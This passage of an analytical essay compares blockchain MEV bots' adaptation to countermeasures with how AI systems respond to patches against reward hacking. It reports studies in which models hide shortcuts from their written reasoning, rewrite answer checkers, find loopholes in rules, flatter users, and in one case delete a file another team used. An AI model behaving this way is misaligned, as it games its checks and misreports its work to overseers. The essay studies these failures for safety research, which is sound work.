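scanning = (η · κₛ − κₜ) / (1 − κₜ/κₛ)

targeted = (1 − η) · κₜ / (1 − κₜ/κₛ)

as long as the first is positive. With κₛ = 200 for scanning bots and κₜ = 100 for targeted ones, the model gives:

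| Chance that scanning bots can compete (η) | Scanning bots | Targeted bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

Each bot in this model keeps the same method. The market switches from one method to the other because some bots leave and others enter, but from outside the switch looks like a single trader responding to the new rule.

The data from Base show both turnover and adaptation. Between the four weeks before the new rule took effect and the four weeks after, the number of active arbitrage bots fell from 983 to 462, and the share that scanned fell from 63% to 25%. Among the scanning bots, 741 disappeared, 120 appeared and only 37 were active in both periods. The median number of times those 37 checked a pool before trading fell from 39 to 12. But the rule can't explain the whole decline, because the weekly number of scanning bots had already fallen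 from 309 to 125 in the three weeks before it took effect.

### Where selection and optimization differ

A competitive market can search much harder than a single owner would. In the earlier example, each probe costs one cent, and a probe that runs after the user's trade can catch a $1 price gap. With S probes in random order, the chance that at least one runs after the trade is S / (S + 1). A single owner would make the most money by sending nine probes, which catch the gap 90% of the time and leave an average profit of 81 cents. Competing bots send 99 probes for 99 cents, which raises the chance to 99% and reduces their combined average profit to zero. MEV may therefore overstate how thoroughly a single optimizer would search if it had to pay for each attempt.

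A single agent can also lose money for months to reach a better position, or hold back from an attack that would alert the designers. Searchers have trouble doing either, because a firm can't sustain losses indefinitely and a rival may take any opportunity it passes up. Competition therefore favours small changes that pay quickly. An AI that plans far ahead could instead choose a substitute that looks nothing like the old strategy, so the MEV record provides little evidence about how such an AI would behave.

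Selection also needs enough competitors. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) describes how some opportunities are highly contested while others go repeatedly to searchers with lasting advantages. *The Bidding Games* (2025) found only five to eight core searchers active each week on the Polygon blockchain. In such a small group, whether a substitute appears depends a lot on what a few people happen to try. The best match for the claim's single agent is the operator who apparently ran all seven bots that specialised in Ethereum's private trades, but that is only one case.

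### Profit that passes to builders and validators

*Searcher Competition in Block Building* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a searcher can keep at most the value a block would lose without its bundle. In the earlier sandwich, the attacker gained 299 USDC before fees. If nobody else has found the victim, the attacker can keep up to 299. If a rival could earn 250 from the same victim, the attacker can keep at most 49. If the rival could earn the full 299, the attacker keeps nothing. The victim loses about 299 in all three cases.

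Only a few searchers need to find an opportunity for the validator to capture its full value. In their model, the validator almost certainly does so if each of n searchers has more than about a log(n)/n chance of finding the opportunity. For 100 searchers, that threshold is 4.6%, or fewer than five finders on average. Data from MEV-Share fit the prediction, since validators typically captured more from a trade when more searchers had tried to backrun it.

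A searcher's margin therefore understates both the harm and the number of people with a reason to keep extraction going. Wu and colleagues found that Titan, a builder with no searcher of its own, earned more than either beaverbuild or rsync, even counting the profits of their searchers. Beaverbuild earned about six times as much from building blocks as its searcher did from arbitrage with centralized exchanges.

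An AI in training usually has no rival that can bid away its reward, so it receives the whole benefit of any loophole it finds, whereas sandwich attackers in October 2024 kept about four cents on the dollar. This suggests that an AI would have more to gain from finding a substitute for a blocked loophole. But rivals also force searchers to keep looking for new methods, and an AI without rivals might settle for one that already works well enough.

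### Changing the rules or changing the agent

MEV countermeasures change what searchers can see, do or earn, but they don't try to change the searchers' goal, which is profit. AI developers can also retrain the system, which might change its goal. If the training gives the AI a reason not to use a blocked strategy, and that reason applies equally to the nearest alternative, the AI won't look for a substitute. This is probably the most important reason not to generalise from searchers to AI.

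The difference matters less if training only adds a narrow penalty. Suppose a sandwich earns a searcher 300 USDC and an exchange reliably fines the searcher 500. The searcher will avoid the sandwich, just as an AI would if its developers subtracted 500 from the same action's score. Both will then choose the best option that isn't penalized. Developers can't easily tell whether they have taught an AI a general principle or a narrow exception, because the two can produce the same behaviour in every case they test.

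The comparison is closer for safeguards outside the AI, such as blocked commands, limited permissions and filters on its output. These don't change the AI's goal, just as MEV countermeasures don't change what searchers want. Heimbach and colleagues describe a similar design for MEV, in which a searcher's program can find backruns by reading complete trades inside secure hardware that limits what information can leave. The searcher still has a reason to look for a way to leak a trade's details to someone who would frontrun it, but the hardware makes that difficult.

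### Who looks for the substitute

People wrote most of the bots in the MEV record, so the record mainly shows that there were substitutes to find. Evidence on how an AI would search for them is recent and limited.

The most direct evidence comes from *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write MEV bots. One AI agent coordinated three others, which collected trading data, planned attacks and tested the code on copies of past blocks. When a test failed, the coordinator sent the problem back to the responsible agent.

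The system first reproduced six strategies from published papers, and human experts checked the code. It then produced five new variants, and the whole project cost less than $60 in model fees. Each variant kept the order of transactions from a known strategy and added a more thorough search for the best trade size, using a routine already in the project's code. The system therefore found close neighbours of known strategies even though nobody had blocked the originals.

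Wen and colleagues report that the variants raised revenue by between 2% and nearly sixteenfold, but their main example shows a problem with these figures. A user sold 369 ETH into a Uniswap pool. By the study's calculation, the older backrun strategy earned 9.8 ETH from this and the new variant earned 71.3 ETH. The study calculated profit at a daily price of about 2,876 USDC per ETH, but the pool's price just before the user's trade was about 2,596. At that price, the older strategy would have earned about 0.9 ETH and the new variant would have lost about 0.3 ETH, so the variant increased the measured profit but made the trade worse.

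The tests also assumed unlimited money and no competing searchers. Even then, one variant earned 496 ETH in constant-product pools, compared with 761 ETH for the strategy it was based on, because the variant's search stopped before it reached the most profitable size.

The experiment on Base comes closest to testing the claim. Because trades there are hidden until they run, Wen and colleagues asked the system to adapt only backruns. They didn't give it a sandwich strategy, so the experiment doesn't show what the system would try after discovering that sandwiching no longer worked.

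Other work uses AI for narrower tasks. *The Bidding Games* applies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to deciding how much to bid for an opportunity. Ye and colleagues simulate an agent that learns which route between blockchains is most reliable. After each failure, it lowers its estimate of that route's chance of success. Suppose it gives one route a chance of 0.8 and an equally profitable one a chance of 0.5, and someone blocks the first. If each failure lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value, the agent will prefer the second route after five failures. Here a single learner substitutes one route for another, but it can choose only from routes the programmer has already listed.

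Ye and colleagues also warn that trading agents with fixed habits would be easy to sandwich, like the regular traders on Base. In their simulations, moderate randomness in the agents' behaviour cut this exposure by more than half.

Cheap AI programming could still make displacement more common, because more small substitutes become worth pursuing as the cost of writing a bot falls. One of the Base bots that attacked predictable traders made only $206 before fees. That wouldn't pay for much of a programmer's time, but it is more than three times what Wen and colleagues spent on model fees.

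### Who writes the patches

Many firms that protect users also take payments from searchers. A builder that refuses sandwich attacks gives up income, and an auction operator has nothing to sell if it hides every trade completely.

Some extraction may therefore survive because designers left a gap on purpose, either because they profit from it or because closing it would also prevent useful backruns, rather than because searchers outwitted them. This makes the record weaker evidence that patches fail when designers want them to work. When pending trades leaked on Base in August 2023, the developers had no obvious reason to keep the leak open, and the attacks stopped around the time they fixed it.

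AI developers have mixed incentives too. A company may prefer a narrow fix to a broader one that would make a popular product less useful or delay its release. If so, the MEV record may be a fair guide to the patches AI companies will make, even if it is a weaker guide to the best patches they could make.

### When searchers stop

Searchers usually quit when an attack costs more than it earns. In Wu and Öz's data, about 5% of a typical scanning bot's attempts succeeded, compared with 43% for targeted bots. Scanning bots spent 2.7 times as much per successful arbitrage as targeted bots, including the cost of failed attempts.

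A higher minimum fee can therefore remove one method but not the other. In the second row of the model's table, scanning bots survive because η · κₛ (120) exceeds κₜ (100). If a new fee raises scanning bots' costs by 50% and targeted bots' costs by 10%, these values fall to 80 and 91, and the scanning bots leave.

They can also come back. In September 2025, scanning briefly revived on Base when new tokens created opportunities that targeted bots couldn't yet find. Fees may also explain part of the nine-month gap between the two waves of attacks on Ethereum's private trades. The last bot of the first wave spent 86% of its gross profit on fees, which left about $34,000. The most active bot of the second wave spent only 37%, after network fees had fallen. The timing is consistent with fees causing the operator to stop, but nobody has shown that they did.

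An AI would face a similar limit only if its objective penalised attempts. If developers reward it for finishing a task and don't penalise failed attempts, it has no reason to stop before it runs out of time or steps. They could penalise computation or suspicious attempts, but a large enough reward would outweigh these penalties, and the AI might switch to methods that use less computation or are harder to notice, much as the surviving scanning bots checked fewer pools. Searchers' willingness to quit is therefore weak reassurance about an AI that isn't penalised for failed attempts.

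### Repair after visible losses

Designers of MEV countermeasures have been able to learn from their mistakes and can try another defence if one fails. Completed trades remain on a public ledger, so researchers can find attacks years later. A victim's slippage tolerance also usually limits the loss on each trade.

The methods behind those trades are harder to see. Luo and colleagues found that 16% of the bots used code deliberately made hard to read. Owners have good reason to hide their code, since attackers took more than $25 million from several MEV bots on April 3, 2023. Leaks between validators and searchers may leave no public trace.

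AI developers can study a model more closely than a blockchain's designers can study searchers. They can repeat the same test thousands of times, examine the model's internal activity and try a change on a copy before releasing it. But a capable AI might behave differently during tests or cause damage before anyone notices. In Arbital's happiness example, patching ends when the AI becomes able to stop its programmers from editing it, and nothing in the MEV record corresponds to that stage.

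People can also accept less displacement when the stakes are high. A countermeasure that removes 99% of sandwich losses leaves traders much better off. But if a safeguard stops 99% of an AI's attempts to cause irreversible harm, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A low displacement ratio can therefore be good for traders, but it doesn't show that a similar safeguard would be enough for a dangerous AI.

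### The claim's three conditions

The market meets the first condition, that the search favours substitutes for the same reasons it favoured the original strategy. Individual bots mostly follow instructions, but their owners look for profit, and competition rewards those who find it. The condition is weaker where few people search or where the remaining profit is too small to attract them.

The second condition is that the domain is too rich for designers to list every relevant alternative. This holds for the whole path from a wallet to a block, but not for the order of trades inside a batch with a uniform price.

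The third condition is that designers lack an exact definition of what they value, and this is where MEV differs most from the AI case. Designers lack one in MEV too, but having it wouldn't stop the attacks, because searchers don't share the designers' aims and designers would still have to enforce it. An exact definition could in principle become an AI's goal, which would make further patches unnecessary. MEV is therefore evidence about what happens when people try to restrict an optimizer whose goal they can't change, but not about whether they could have given it a better goal.

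## What happens when AI systems are patched

Researchers have also tested directly how AI systems respond to patches, so the argument doesn't have to rest on MEV alone. The best-known case is much older, but most of the experiments date from 2026 and concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

### Eurisko's two fleets

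A commenter on Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as a real AI that had several times found a nearby strategy after a patch. One of its tasks was designing fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame with more than 100 pages of rules. It simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet. Eurisko's fleet won the US national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

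Lenat, in *EURISKO*, describes the 1981 fleet as 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. Lenat's two accounts mention three tactics that the organisers then blocked:

| Tactic in 1981 | Rule change for 1982 |
|---|---|
| A tiny ship that nobody could hit would hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs | No repairs |
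| Fighters carried their own launching equipment and jettisoned it, so they needed no carrier | The design became illegal |
| Damaged warships swapped places at once with fuel ships in the rear, which were also warships | Swapping takes longer |

Some of the proposed changes were narrow patches. In a February draft of *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) suggested that an attacker who rolled a 12 should always hit a fighter. Housman also complained that designers in general were buying weapons just to absorb damage, so Eurisko wasn't alone in exploiting the rules. A less extreme version of Eurisko's fleet had taken second place in 1981.

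According to Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This was a fairly close substitute for the blocked swap, since both got damaged ships out of the way. But the 1982 fleet as a whole was almost the opposite of the first, with mostly very fast ships and no armour. Eurisko carried over general rules, such as choosing values close to the extreme, but many of its old designs were now illegal or useless.

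Eurisko's case shows that a program can find a new winning strategy after a rule change, but the new strategy wasn't especially close to the old one. Lenat's accounts also cover only one round of rule changes between the two wins. Lenat helped the program, too. He reviewed its work after every 12 hours or so of running, removed rules he thought were bad, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and the program 40%.

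### A penalty on the explanation

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features typical of hacks became 26% more common in its solutions.

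If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the figures would look like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The rise in the total may have been unrelated to the penalty, because training reinforces any hack that earns a reward. The change in what the model mentioned is easier to attribute to the penalty, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning.

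The penalty applied to the model's description of the shortcut, while the shortcut itself was still rewarded. The nearest unpenalized option was to take the same shortcut and describe it differently, so the result closely fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim. It doesn't show that the model would have found a new shortcut if Google had blocked the old one. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

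*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in openly available models. Models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour still learned to hack, but in their written reasoning they described an honest attempt at the task.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

Liu and colleagues came much closer to reproducing Arbital's happiness example, with an experiment that adds a patch after each successful exploit:

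1. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and learns how outcomes will be scored. It then writes several plans.
2. A second model simulates the results of each plan and scores them.
3. Each successful exploit becomes a written patch, which the first model sees in the next round.
4. Training rewards plans that score well and obey every patch. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing.

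For 32 of the 72 sets of rules, Liu and colleagues started from real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. In ten rounds, the model found loopholes corresponding to 61% of those amendments. Without training, the same model found 43% when it saw a growing list of patches, so the patches alone don't explain its success.

In one run on US drug-patent rules, the model found its first loopholes in the order in which they were closed in reality. The first was repeatedly delaying generic drugs, which Congress restricted in 2003. The second was paying rivals to stay out of the market, which a 2013 Supreme Court decision opened to antitrust challenges. The model then found loopholes that bills still before Congress in 2026 would close.

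Liu and colleagues extended five of the experiments to 100 rounds:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model found loopholes throughout, and the later ones often used the same mechanism in language that appeared to comply. But scores mostly peaked early and then declined, and hardly any plans passed at the end. The patches made exploitation less rewarding without ending it. They may also have made honest plans harder to write, since a plan had to satisfy dozens of patches.

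Parts of the design encouraged substitution. A plan earned extra reward for beating the best score so far, and a language model wrote the patches, many of which left the underlying exploit available. When Liu and colleagues made the penalty for bad outcomes 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

### Searching for the next exploit first

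Developers can also look for substitute exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that attacks coding tasks. One known exploit was to download a newer release of the software and copy the fix from it. The agent tried the known exploits and searched for others, finding many that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. The developers repeated the process until the agent could no longer cheat on any task. This is stronger evidence that no exploits remain than a period without detected cheating after a single patch, though a more capable model might find exploits the agent missed.

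*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures how often an attacking model can write incorrect code that still passes a task's tests. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of programming problems, but on only 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. To repair a task, another model writes a test that must reject the attacker's code and accept the correct solution. This blocks the exploit the attacker found, but other incorrect solutions might still pass.

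Closing gaps can work well when the model can't train against the new defences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that making its test environments harder to exploit cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks models solved correctly. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The benchmark tests finished models, whereas the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment kept learning after every patch, so the reduction probably overstates how well the same defences would hold during further training.

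### Fixes that spread to other exploits

Training against one exploit can also reduce others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward and another, the Auditor, to detect the exploitation. It covers three exploits: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), padding answers because longer ones score better, and gaming the tests for code.

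The method reduced sycophancy and padding even when its training covered only the other one:

| | Before | Trained only on the other exploit | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| Answer length (tokens, or pieces of words) | 347 | 178 | 165 |

Training on the other exploit alone produced more than 90% of the improvement from training on all three. This is a diffusion of benefits rather than displacement.

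Hacking itself spread in the same way. Training a model only to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The exploits therefore seem to share something that training can strengthen or weaken. But they share it only to a degree, since an Auditor needed examples of code gaming to detect it reliably. Even training on all three exploits left sycophancy at 39.2%.

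Another method changes the circumstances in which a model hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, arithmetic puzzles along with the program that checked the answers. The models could cheat by rewriting this program to accept any answer. During training, the instructions described this loophole, and both models used it nearly every time. Cheating almost disappeared in the final test, where the instructions left out the description.

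This technique, called inoculation prompting, links the exploit to an instruction that mentions it, so that the model doesn't learn to cheat in general. No substitute exploit appeared, but the method didn't block the original one either. The result covers one exploit in a simple setting, and the models may cheat again if a later instruction describes a loophole.

Neither method directly teaches a model why a rule exists, which is closer to what Armstrong hoped an AI could infer from patches. MiMo-V2.6's developers tried to get nearer to this by adding examples of tasks with corrected reasoning before the main reward-based training, and found that these improved the model's alignment. But they also closed exploits in the training tasks, so the examples weren't their only defence.

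Some current models rarely hack in tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. High rates therefore aren't inevitable, but we can't tell from a comparison between companies which training methods made the difference.

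### Speed, closeness and harm compared with MEV

A model in training can respond to a patch faster than most searchers did. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each patch took effect in the next round, and the model found most of the historical loopholes within ten rounds. The operator behind the seven Ethereum bots usually took up to a week to replace one. Eurisko had months to prepare because the tournament was annual.

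The substitute in Google's run was closer to the original than almost anything in the MEV record, because the shortcut didn't have to change. The nearest parallel is the Solana attackers who split the sale to disguise their sandwich attacks. Eurisko's second fleet is more like a trading firm taking its general skills into a different business.

Total harm is the hardest to compare. The estimates of MEV displacement are up to about 6% on Ethereum and about 27% on Solana, but the AI studies have no equivalent figures. They mostly count exploits or award points in a simulation, and an exploit can be anything from a padded answer to serious damage. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.
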